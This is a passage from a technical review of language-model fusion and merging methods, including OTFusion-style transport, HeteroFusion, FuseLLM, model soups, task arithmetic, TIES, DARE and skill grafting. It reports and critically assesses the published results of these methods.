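Each row of a feature map adds up to 1/n, where n is the number of host features. OTFusion includes factors that cancel such fractions, but the printed formula does not. With 2,048 host features, the two feature maps would shrink the donor's weights by a factor of about four million, and the formula would do little more than reduce the selected neurons' weights by the fraction α. The group's code may rescale the maps, but the paper does not describe such a step. Shrinking the same neurons' weights without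 any donor would be a useful control.

### Training after fusion

An optional last step fine-tunes the fused model on examples from the host's language or specialism. Cui and colleagues treat each weight as the sum of a host part and a transferred part. To avoid overwriting what came from the donor, they freeze the transferred part and train only the host part, then add the two together.

Freezing cannot guarantee this, because the network uses only the sum of the transferred and host parts of each weight. If the transferred part is fixed at +0.06, training can lower the host part by 0.06 and cancel it. Apart from details such as weight decay, which pulls trained weights towards zero, the procedure is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning that starts from the fused weights. Fusion may still provide a better starting point, the benefit Cui and colleagues emphasise in their results.

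### Results

The table gives average scores in percent. The Malay row is the plain average of five subject areas. The donors were Llama models, except in finance, where the donor was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Host's specialism | Host alone | After fusion | After fusion and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 41.7 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| Indonesian | 38.43 | 39.18 | 39.30 |
| Cantonese | 25.26 | 27.41 | 27.44 |
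| Thai | 41 | 45 | 50 |
| Finance | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| Medicine | 46.30 | 46.23 | 47.87 |

The Malay result is the most reliable because the benchmark has about 24,000 questions. Fusion and training together added 3.3 to 6.5 points depending on the subject, with the smallest gain in language and the largest in the humanities. Fusion alone added 2.1 to 3.9 points.

The Indonesian gain of 0.87 points is much weaker evidence. On a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect, the score rose from 59.6% to 60.0%, which is two more correct answers out of 500. On school science questions, most of which have four options, it rose from 23.4% to 23.7%, while guessing would give about 25%. The Cantonese host also started at the level of guessing. A model that guesses can gain a point or two by favouring a different answer letter, without learning anything about the subject.

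The largest single gain came on Thai school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 50% to 64% with fusion alone and to 72% after training. Guessing cannot explain this gain, because the problems require a written-out answer. On the other two Thai tests, fusion alone lowered one score by 2 points and left the other unchanged. All of the average gain in medicine came after training.

Fusion did little harm to the hosts' general abilities. Average scores on five tests of common sense and basic science stayed close to those of the original hosts.

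### How much the donor contributed

In Malay, fusion alone accounts for 2.7 of the 4.8 points gained on average. The other 2.1 points came with training, and fine-tuning the original host on the same examples might have produced a similar improvement. Cui and colleagues report that fusion followed by training beat both ordinary fine-tuning and distillation in every domain, but they give only normalised scores for these comparisons, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

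One of their scales subtracts the average score of all the methods in a domain from each method's score and divides by the standard deviation. Three methods scoring 40.0%, 40.1% and 40.2% then get the same normalised scores as three scoring 30%, 40% and 50%. Their other scale always gives the best method 1 and the worst 0. Neither scale shows whether fusion beat fine-tuning by five points or a tenth of a point.

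An experiment with donors of different sizes casts more doubt on the idea that the host absorbs a larger model's knowledge. With the same 1B Malay host and training after fusion, a 1B donor raised the average to 45.9%, an 8B donor to 46.5% and a 32B donor to 46.9%. The 1B donor, though no larger than the host, produced 87% of the gain from the 8B donor and did slightly better on questions about language. Moving from a 1B to a 32B donor added only about one point, though Cui and colleagues read the upward trend as a sign that larger donors have more to offer.

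The results may reflect some transfer of knowledge, especially in Thai mathematics. But fusion may also have acted partly as a general disturbance that happens to help a weak model. Repeating the fusion with the donor's neurons in scrambled order would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Moving adapters between model families

A trained network can also select what to transfer. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2026) describes HeteroFusion, which moves LoRA adapters between the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the transfer is between different designs more than between different sizes.

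Of the two small tables in a LoRA adapter, one (A) determines which input patterns the adapter responds to, and the other (B) determines what it does with them. HeteroFusion pairs components with the same role, such as the query tables in attention. A separate transfer network reads the adapters of both models and proposes a correction to the host's B:

B_new = B + α·ΔB.

The host's A stays fixed, so the adapter keeps responding to the same patterns and only its outputs change. Chen and colleagues train the transfer network on 300 examples from each task involved, including the donors' tasks. HeteroFusion's output is a single ordinary adapter.

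They tested it on six information-extraction tasks, such as finding the names of vehicles in a text, and scored it by F1, which penalises both false alarms and omissions. With Qwen donors and a Llama host, the average was 71.38. A Llama model adapted with the same small set of examples but no donors averaged 67.60, which puts the benefit of the donors at 3.8 points. *Transport and Merge* lacks this comparison in plain scores. Separate Llama models, each trained fully for one task, averaged 78.42.

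Most of the gain came from one task, extracting manufacturing terms, where the score rose from 63.29 to 77.48. Two of the six scores fell slightly. The main result uses the most favourable of six starting adapters for the host, and the least favourable gave an average of 68.49.

Some of the improvement could come from the additional trainable network, even if the donors' weights carried no useful information. The group's test of removing the alignment step does not settle this, because they considered fusion without alignment impossible and reported the best single donor's score (36.49) instead.

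*LS-Merge* (Soro, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an auxiliary network, but this one compresses whole sets of weights into a shared code. *LS-Merge* merges the encoded models and then decodes the result into weights.

### Distilling first and merging afterwards

An older approach uses distillation, which does not require matching neurons across designs. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, called their version FuseLLM. Each donor reads the same text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Since models split text differently, the method matches tokens with similar spelling, such as "immediate" and "immediately". It then keeps the probabilities from whichever model predicted the text best, and trains the host on

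0.9 × (error on the real text) + 0.1 × (difference from the chosen probabilities).

The host was Llama-2 7B, and the donor models supplying probabilities were Llama-2 itself, OpenLLaMA and MPT, all of similar size. Training on 1.8 billion tokens took about 33 hours on eight GPUs. The host's average score on 27 reasoning tasks rose from 39.70% to 41.75%. Training on the same text without the donors' probabilities gave 40.44%, so the probabilities added about 1.3 points. Distilling from the larger Llama-2 13B gave 40.88%.

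FuseLLM was less successful at passing on programming skill, where the donors were stronger than the host. OpenLLaMA and MPT scored 18.11% and 17.26%, while the host rose only from 14.63% to 15.56%. The researchers blamed the weaker host and a shortage of code in the training text.

*FuseChat* (Wan, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) added merging as a second stage. It started with OpenChat, a 7B chat model, and five donors with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It distilled each donor into a separate copy of OpenChat, producing five models with the same design and base, which are much easier to merge than the original donors. To combine them, the method keeps the weight changes that vary most between the copies, discards any of these that go against the majority direction, and gives more influence to copies with larger changes.

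The models were scored on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. OpenChat scored 6.84, and fine-tuning it on the same data without donors raised that to 6.88. The five distilled copies scored between 7.17 and 7.24, and merging them raised the score to 7.38, so most of the gain came from distillation. The merging rule also mattered, since plain averaging of the five copies gave 7.03, worse than any of them alone.

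As in *Transport and Merge*, a much larger donor brought little extra benefit. The 72B donor scored 7.59 and the 7B donor, Starling, scored 7.01, but the copies distilled from them scored 7.23 and 7.22. A small host may be unable to learn most of what a large donor could add, or the benefit may come largely from training on a second model's probabilities, whatever that model's size.

Token matching remains a weak point of these methods. In *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed matching rules may not work well in every context, and replace them with probabilistic matching.

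### Safety

None of the four main studies, *Transport and Merge*, HeteroFusion, FuseLLM and FuseChat, measured how the fused model responds to harmful requests. *Transport and Merge* came closest to a safety test by using an Indonesian version of TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score rose from 35.9% to 36.6% after fusion and training.

Cui and colleagues warn that fusion may pass on biases, factual errors and unsafe behaviour from the donor, a risk they consider inherent in any method that reuses weights directly. They recommend evaluating the fused model for safety and, where necessary, giving it further safety training. Restricting the transfer to 128 neurons per table does not guard against this risk, because the method selects neurons by their activity, without information about which behaviours they support.

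The donor's probabilities may also reflect unwanted tendencies, even though distillation copies no donor weights. With either distillation or weight transfer, a change in refusals could come from the donor or from the extra training. Separating these causes in *Transport and Merge* would require measuring the donor's harmful response rate, and the rates of both the original host and the fused model before and after the same fine-tuning.

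## Adding and subtracting fine-tuning changes

Models fine-tuned from the same base usually keep corresponding neurons in the same positions, so a developer can combine their weights with ordinary arithmetic, without matching up neurons first. In 2022, researchers averaged the weights of models fine-tuned for the same task. Another group, with some of the same members, added, subtracted and scaled the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, and most later merging methods build on that idea.

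### Model soups

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They keep the version that scores best on held-out examples and discard the rest. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues instead averaged the weights of these versions.

A uniform soup averages all the fine-tuned versions. A greedy soup starts with the best version and works down the ranking, keeping each new version only if adding it to the average does not lower held-out accuracy. The group tested both on 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the average result across five harder image sets, including sketches and unusual photographs.

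| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on harder sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup nearly matched the ensemble but took only as much compute to run as a single model. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best version on ImageNet because it included all the poor ones. Gains were smaller for a much larger image model, where a greedy soup raised accuracy from 90.78% to 90.94%, a record at the time.

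Wortsman and colleagues plotted the error around pairs of fine-tuned models and found a basin whose lowest point often lay between the two. Averaging the models' weights helped more when fine-tuning had moved them away from the base model in more different directions. Very high learning rates removed this benefit, and the averaged models, called soups, then performed worse than ensembles.

### Task vectors

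All the ingredients of a soup perform the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, extended the approach to models fine-tuned for different tasks. They defined a task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base.

A developer can add this list of changes back to the base at any strength λ:

θ_new = θ_base + λτ.

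If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. Setting λ to 1 restores the fine-tuned value, λ = ½ gives 0.515, and λ = −1 gives 0.47. The group studied three operations:

- Addition uses τ₁ + τ₂ to give one model two skills.
- Negation uses −τ to weaken a behaviour.
- Analogy uses τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) for a fourth task D, when A is to B as C is to D.

Adding two task vectors with λ = ½ is the same as averaging the two models. A larger λ keeps more of each change. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing several values on held-out data.

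#### Addition

The group fine-tuned CLIP separately for eight tasks, including recognising traffic signs, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. They divided each merged model's accuracy on a task by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task. Adding two task vectors preserved 98.9% of the accuracy on average. The best model made from all eight preserved 91.2%, but it was more useful overall.

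Adding a task vector from another model can also improve a model on its own task. The researchers tried adding each of 427 task vectors from public models to language models fine-tuned for four text classification tasks. Adding the best vector for each task, chosen on held-out data, raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

#### Negation

The group fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic online comments so that it would produce more toxic text. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model to make its text less toxic. They used an automatic classifier to check a thousand samples from each model for toxicity.

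| Model | Toxic samples | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Original plus random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. The small rise in perplexity is less informative, because the researchers picked the largest λ that kept the rise within 0.5.

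Negation also removed image skills. It lowered the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. It worked less well when fine-tuning had improved the model little, as in recognising celebrities. Ilharco and colleagues note that this limits the method for behaviours the model already shows strongly. Further training on such a behaviour changes the model little, and the task vector gives no clear direction to reverse.

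#### Analogy

Suppose a developer has Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled Yelp reviews. The developer can fine-tune one model to classify the Amazon reviews and two others simply to predict the text of each site. The estimated task vector for classifying Yelp reviews is then

τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text).

The analogy raised the Yelp accuracy of a medium-sized version of T5, a Google language model, from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% from training on labelled Yelp reviews. The large version gained only 0.1 points. In a similar test with photographs and sketches of objects, analogies improved accuracy by 3.4 points, about as much as training on a hundred labelled images of the missing kind.

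### Interference and the TIES method

Adding more task vectors lowers accuracy because the models' changes to the same weights interfere with each other. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies two forms of this interference.

One problem comes from changes that hardly matter. For eleven fine-tuned models, the group kept only the largest 20% of the entries in each task vector and reset the others to zero, with almost no loss of performance. But the small entries dilute the large ones when the vectors are averaged. If one of eight models needs a weight to rise by 0.8 and the other seven barely change it, the average rise is only about 0.1.

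The other form is a conflict in direction, where fine-tuning raises a weight in one model and lowers it in another. These conflicts appeared even between two models and became more common as the number of models grew.

TIES deals with both in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and choose the sign of the total.
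3. Average only the non-zero changes that have the chosen sign.

The developer then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base. Here is the calculation for two models with three weights, keeping the two largest entries of each task vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's change | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second model's change | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| First, trimmed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
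| Second, trimmed | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total after trimming | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| TIES result | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.3 | −0.025 | 0.5 |

The changes to weight 1 add up to a positive number, so TIES drops the −0.3 and keeps the first model's full change of 0.9. Plain averaging shrinks that change to 0.3. Weight 3 increased in both models, so the two methods give the same result there.

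The second model's fine-tuning lowered weight 1 by 0.3, but the merged model has that weight 0.9 higher than the base. If the second skill depended on the decrease, TIES may hurt it more than averaging would. TIES chooses the sign by the size of the changes, so it tends to drop a model's small changes when they conflict with larger ones, even when the small changes matter.

In tests, the gains usually outweighed this drawback. The table shows average scores on seven language tasks for T5 and eight image tasks for CLIP. Task arithmetic and TIES used settings tuned on held-out data.

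| Method | T5-base | T5-large | Small CLIP | Large CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Plain averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

TIES beat task arithmetic by between 0.7 and 3.6 points, but was still 8 to 17 points below the separate models.

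Yadav and colleagues traced much of the remaining loss in performance to wrongly chosen signs. In a test with eleven language tasks, TIES scored 66.4. The score rose to 72.0 when they took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, though merging is meant to avoid such joint training. That model itself scored 73.1.

### Dropping changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that a model can do without most of its fine-tuning changes, even when they are removed at random. Their method, DARE, sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size.

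A neuron adds up the effects of many weights, so the larger survivors make up for the missing changes on average. Let Δwⱼ be the change to the weight on input xⱼ. The expected change in the neuron's sum stays at Σ Δwⱼxⱼ, but random dropping adds noise with variance

p/(1 − p) · Σ (Δwⱼxⱼ)².

The factor in front is 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99. The noise can still be small compared with the total if thousands of tiny changes contribute to that total. The fine-tuning changes Yu and colleagues measured were usually below 0.002. Removing 90% of them barely affected the models, and the largest models tolerated losing 99%. Continued pre-training, which is further training on large amounts of general text, produced changes of around 0.03. Changes fifteen times larger also make the noise fifteen times larger, and DARE failed in this case.

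Rescaling is essential. Without it, dropping even 30% or 40% of the changes noticeably hurt performance.

Dropping changes at random helps merging because the remaining changes rarely affect the same weights. If two task vectors each keep a random tenth of their entries, they overlap at only about 1% of weights. Yu and colleagues used DARE with task arithmetic to merge 13-billion-parameter models for chat, mathematics and programming. The merged chat and mathematics model scored 3.18% higher on school mathematics problems than the mathematics model alone. A common variant, DARE-TIES, drops changes at random and then applies the TIES sign rule.

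### Interpolating along an arc

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, comes from computer graphics. It moves from one list of weights to another along an arc instead of a straight line. If u and v have the same length and Ω is the angle between them, the point a fraction t of the way along is

[sin((1 − t)Ω)·u + sin(tΩ)·v] / sin Ω.

Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71, while SLERP gives the midpoint of the arc between them, which still has length 1. The two methods usually give nearly the same result on the full weights of two models with a common base, because fine-tuning changes each model so little that their weight vectors point in almost the same direction.

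According to *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025), SLERP combines only two models at a time. The paper also notes that results depend on the models and settings, and that simple averaging can beat DARE-TIES.

### Searching for the mixing weights

All these methods leave the developer to decide how strongly to apply each model. A greedy soup automates this choice with a simple search. Wortsman and colleagues also trained a separate mixing weight for each model in each layer, which raised ImageNet accuracy from the greedy soup's 81.03% to 81.37% but required loading all the models into memory at once. AdaMerging, a later method, learns a weight for each task or layer from unlabelled data.

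Another option is evolutionary search, which varies a population of merging recipes and keeps the most successful. Akiba and colleagues applied this to whole recipes, and Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination*, use it to decide which parts of the models to merge. In their image models, merging did the most damage in the multilayer perceptron layers (which process each position separately), less in attention layers, and hardly any in normalisation layers. The search therefore merges some components and keeps several versions of others, balancing accuracy against storage. A small routing network picks which versions to use for each input. The result takes up more space than a single merged model.

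Evans (2026), in *Model Merging by Output Space Projection*, calculates the mixing weights directly. Let δₖ be the change that model k made to a layer, and let Dₖ be a table that scales each row of that change. The method chooses the scales that minimise

Σⱼ ‖h(xⱼ; θ_base + Σₖ Dₖδₖ) − yⱼ‖²,

where h is the output of the whole network, the xⱼ are sample inputs and the yⱼ are the desired outputs, which can be correct labels or the fine-tuned models' own outputs. If the network's outputs change in proportion to the weights, this is an ordinary least-squares problem and a computer can find the best solution exactly. Plain averaging of K models is the special case in which every scale is 1/K. Evans reports lower squared error than task arithmetic, soups and DARE on the same validation data. The method was designed to minimise squared error, so this does not necessarily mean that the merged model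 answers more questions correctly.

### Why addition works

The assumption that outputs change in proportion to weights also gives a simple account of interference. Let f(x; θ) be a model's output on input x, and let g(x) list how strongly that output responds to each weight. Close to the base,

f(x; θ_base + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + g(x)·τ₁ + g(x)·τ₂.

If x belongs to the first task, the last term is interference from the second task. It disappears when the second task vector changes only weights, or combinations of weights, that don't affect the model's outputs on inputs from the first task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) uses the term "weight disentanglement" for the general property that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task.

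Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually nearly perpendicular, and suspected that this limits interference. But perpendicular task vectors can still interfere. For example, if g(x) = (1, 1), the perpendicular vectors τ₁ = (1, 0) and τ₂ = (0, 1) shift the output on x by the same amount.

The straight-line approximation also doesn't fully explain why task arithmetic works in ordinary models. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with versions whose outputs change in proportion to changes in their weights. These versions were better at negation and kept a larger share of their own accuracy after addition, but their absolute accuracy after addition was clearly lower than that of the ordinary models.

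Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN-Merging*, found a practical case where nearly perpendicular changes still interfered with each other. They wanted to improve a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering but often ignores instructions about format, by merging in the task vector of an instruction-following model with the same base. The main directions of the two models' task vectors had similarities below 0.1 throughout the network, where 0 means perpendicular. But a simple merge could stop the model from writing the marker that ends its thinking, so its reasoning ran into its answer and the output broke requirements such as length limits.

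Their remedy removes the part of the instruction task vector that would alter the model's behaviour at these markers. Suppose a neuron's input at a marker is (1, 0), and the change to its weights is (0.3, 0.2). This would shift the neuron's sum by 0.3. Replacing the change with (0, 0.2) leaves the sum at the marker unchanged, but can still alter the sum for other inputs. The method uses a small set of reasoning examples to correct the task vector across the whole network, then strengthens the parts that make the model attend to instructions. Huang and colleagues report that this substantially improved instruction following on four benchmarks and preserved reasoning and general ability on nine others.

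This fits the earlier finding by Cao and colleagues that differences in internal activations predicted failed merges much better than conflicts between weight changes.

### Model size and number of models

The first experiments used models that are small by current standards. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight fine-tuned versions of Google's PaLM-2, with sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. Merging reduced performance less for larger models and for models fine-tuned from a base that could already follow instructions. On kinds of task not included in the fine-tuning, merges of eight large models often beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task. The choice of merging method made little difference at the largest sizes.

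Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to 10,866 merged models. They trained nine experts in mathematics, science and programming from each of several Qwen2.5 base models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The average loss of a merge of k experts with N parameters closely followed

L = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b).

L∞ is a floor on the loss that falls as models get larger, A sets how much there is to gain from merging more experts, and b is a small correction. In the theory behind the formula, averaging k task vectors divides their random variation by k. Where the loss surface curves upwards, this variation raises the expected loss, so the loss it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/k. If b is zero, going from one expert to two lowers the loss by half of A, while going from five to six lowers it by only a thirtieth of A.

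Merging six experts gave about 90% of the improvement from merging nine. Scores on ordinary benchmarks levelled off earlier, after about three experts. With eight experts at 32 billion parameters, the four merging methods tested differed by about 2% or less.

The formula describes the average over many possible sets of experts and, in the main comparison, over all nine subjects. Adding a chemistry expert to a merge can lower this average while making the merged model worse at algebra. The experts were also unusually compatible because they shared a training recipe and all learned from solutions written by the model DeepSeek-R1.

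In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged models that others had fine-tuned and published. For each of four Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they merged random selections from twelve fine-tuned versions. The table gives the change from the base model in average score on sixteen benchmarks, in percentage points.

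| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Model Stock averages the fine-tuned versions of a model, then moves the result back towards the base model, going further when the versions differ more. TSV-Merge and Iso-C split the fine-tuning changes into their main directions and rebalance them, which had worked well for image models. In this study, both methods moved the weights several times further from the base than the other methods did, and the researchers link this to the losses.

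Only a quarter of the published versions beat their own base model on these benchmarks, so the merged model was better than most of the versions in it. For three of the four bases, the task arithmetic merge of all twelve versions also beat the best single one. TIES did poorly partly because the study kept only the largest 10% of changes and applied them at a tenth of full strength, so the merged model could hardly differ from the base.

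These gains are compatible with the severe losses that Cao and colleagues found when merging eight task-specific models. Hitit and colleagues asked whether merging improves general ability, and an average score across general tasks can rise even if the merged model loses a special skill that one of the original models had. Anyone merging models to acquire a particular skill needs to test that skill separately.

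### Moving a task vector to another base

Developers regularly replace their base models, and repeating all the earlier fine-tuning on each new one is expensive. A task vector from the old base might save some of that work:

θ_new = θ_new base + λ·τ_old.

The two bases must have the same architecture, because each entry of τ changes one particular weight. Neurons in the same position must also play the same role in both. If the new base is a further-trained version of the old one, most neurons probably still have their old roles. *RAIN-Merging* relies on this kind of relationship when it computes the instruction task vector from a common base and adds it to the reasoning model.

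Even with a shared history, the old task vector may not work on the new base. It improved the old model's outputs because of how those outputs responded to changes in each weight, and further training can alter that response. Yu and colleagues found that continued pre-training changes weights far more than fine-tuning does, so the new base may be much further from the old one than the fine-tuned model was. At a minimum, the developer should choose λ again and compare the result with the new base, both as it is and after ordinary fine-tuning.

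If the developer trained the new base from a different random start, its neurons will be in a different order. The two-neuron networks from the first section show the problem. Network B's first neuron reads x1 and has an output weight of 2, and its second reads x2 and has an output weight of 3. If fine-tuning strengthens B's response to x1 by raising the first output weight to 2.5, the task vector for the output weights is (0.5, 0).

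Network A computes the same function with its neurons in the opposite order, so its output weights are 3 and 2. Adding (0.5, 0) gives 3.5 and 2, which strengthens the response to x2 instead. The developer has to reorder the task vector to (0, 0.5) first, which gives the correct weights of 3 and 2.5.

In a full layer, let P be the table that puts the old base's neurons in the new base's order, and let Q do the same for the previous layer. The reordered change is

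ΔW_new = P·ΔW_old·Qᵀ.

The formula is exact when the two base models are identical except for the order of their neurons. Separately trained models match only approximately, and transformers may need rotations as well as reordering. Base models of different widths or depths require the transport maps described in the previous section. Ilharco and colleagues moved task vectors only between models with the same starting weights, though they considered neuron matching a promising way around this limit. Rinaldi and colleagues proposed one such method in 2025.

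### Merging in practice

Much public merging uses MergeKit, an open-source toolkit that Song and Zheng credit with making these methods accessible to non-specialists. The user lists the models, a method and the mixing weights, and the program produces a new model. Hitit and colleagues added the methods it lacked and used it for all their merges. Merging does not need specialised hardware, and Yu and colleagues merged their 13-billion-parameter models on ordinary processors.

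Because merging takes so little compute, people can try many recipes and publish the one with the highest benchmark score. Merged models, including a 7-billion-parameter model made with DARE, have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Some of that success may come from choosing among many attempts, so a fair test needs questions that weren't used to select the model.

Yadav, Vu and colleagues describe two ways that companies building large models use merging, one of which is to combine versions of a single model from different training stages, settings or mixtures of data. They cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 as models whose developers used merging. The averaging of training snapshots in A.X K2 is another example of this approach.

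The other use is to train experts separately and merge them into one model. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, described such merges in a 2025 report, which Hitit and colleagues cite as evidence that a merged model can keep much of each expert's ability in its own field but does not surpass the experts there. Merging can also be an intermediate step, as when Awasthy and colleagues in 2025 merged models trained for different objectives into a stronger teacher, then distilled that teacher into another model.

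## Extracting a small subnetwork that carries one skill

A task vector has an entry for every weight in a model, but a new skill may depend on very few of those entries. DARE keeps a random tenth of them. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) found in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* that about one in ten thousand can be enough if a search picks the right ones. Extracting everything a skill uses, including what the base model already supplied, is much harder. Later work has had more success with training methods that make skills separable from the start.

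### Grafting a few thousand weights

Panigrahi and colleagues build a grafted model by taking some weights from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base.

The mask γ has a 1 for each weight to copy from the fine-tuned model and a 0 for each weight to leave at its base value. The formula is equivalent to θ_base + γ ⊙ τ, the base plus a task vector with most of its entries set to zero.

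Trying every mask would take far too long, and ordinary training can't adjust zeros and ones gradually. The group therefore gave each weight a trainable score and converted it into a number between 0 and 1. The search starts with the weights that moved most during fine-tuning, then adds and drops weights over about a hundred training steps to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. The starting selection performs much worse on its own, so the weights that moved most aren't necessarily the most important.

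The main tests used RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, fine-tuned on up to 4,096 examples per category. Each mask selected fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model. The table shows average percentages over six tasks of each kind.

| Tasks | Score, fine-tuned | Score, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, such as film reviews | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
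| Pairs of sentences, such as paraphrases | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in its answers but only 80% of them are correct, its error is 10 points. The fine-tuned models were badly overconfident, and the grafted models were much less so.

Grafted models also did better on unfamiliar data. A model fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question scored 62.1% at judging whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, while its grafted version scored 80.1%. Retraining just the grafted weights from their base values gave 66.4%, so changing only a few weights doesn't explain the whole benefit.

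These results suggest that a graft can carry a skill without some of the side effects of fine-tuning, such as overconfidence. But the search selects weights only for performance on the task, so it could keep a weight that helps with the task and also supports an unwanted behaviour. The group did not test grafts for harmful behaviour. Any harmful behaviour in the base model would probably remain, since 99.99% of the grafted model's weights come from the base.

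The result also depends on the fine-tuning method. The main experiments used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a more common optimiser for language models, small grafts from models trained on one task performed poorly unless fine-tuning included a penalty on the total change to the weights. GPT-2 needed a larger mask, covering 0.05% of its weights.

### How far tasks share weights

Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and searched for a separate mask for each task. The masks overlapped very little, though those for similar tasks, such as two kinds of review classification, overlapped more. Each graft helped mainly with its own task and a few related ones. Combining the masks for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the accuracy gained on those tasks, and ten more steps of mask training raised this to about 80%.

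Masks for larger models show more sharing. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to a general and a mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B and marked the 1% of channels (individual outputs of a weight table) whose activations differed most. Their method, ACT, adds the task vector only to the rows of weights that produce those channels, then briefly fine-tunes the whole model on 1,500 examples per ability.

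The channels for English mathematics and Arabic mathematics overlapped by 25%, while those for mathematics and science overlapped by 68% in English and 81% in Arabic. Jin and colleagues describe abilities as naturally disentangled, but their figures support this claim much better for languages than for subjects. A developer who wanted a donor's Arabic mathematics without its Arabic science would mostly copy channels that both skills use.

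Only 4% to 6% of the marked channels were also among the 1% whose weights had changed most, so the size of a change is again a poor guide to its importance. Some kinds of training do leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, effectively changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in ten models. Even 5% of a model with 7 billion weights is 350 million, and the changes were spread across nearly every weight table.

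### Pruning a general model into a narrow one

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to keep one skill and delete the rest of the network, whereas a graft leaves the rest of the base model in place.

Their first experiments used an artificial puzzle about strings of zeros and ones. A simple subtask is to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd. A composite subtask is to do the same for the nine positions covered by three simple subtasks. The group trained small networks on two families of subtasks that had no positions in common. Each family had three simple subtasks and one composite.

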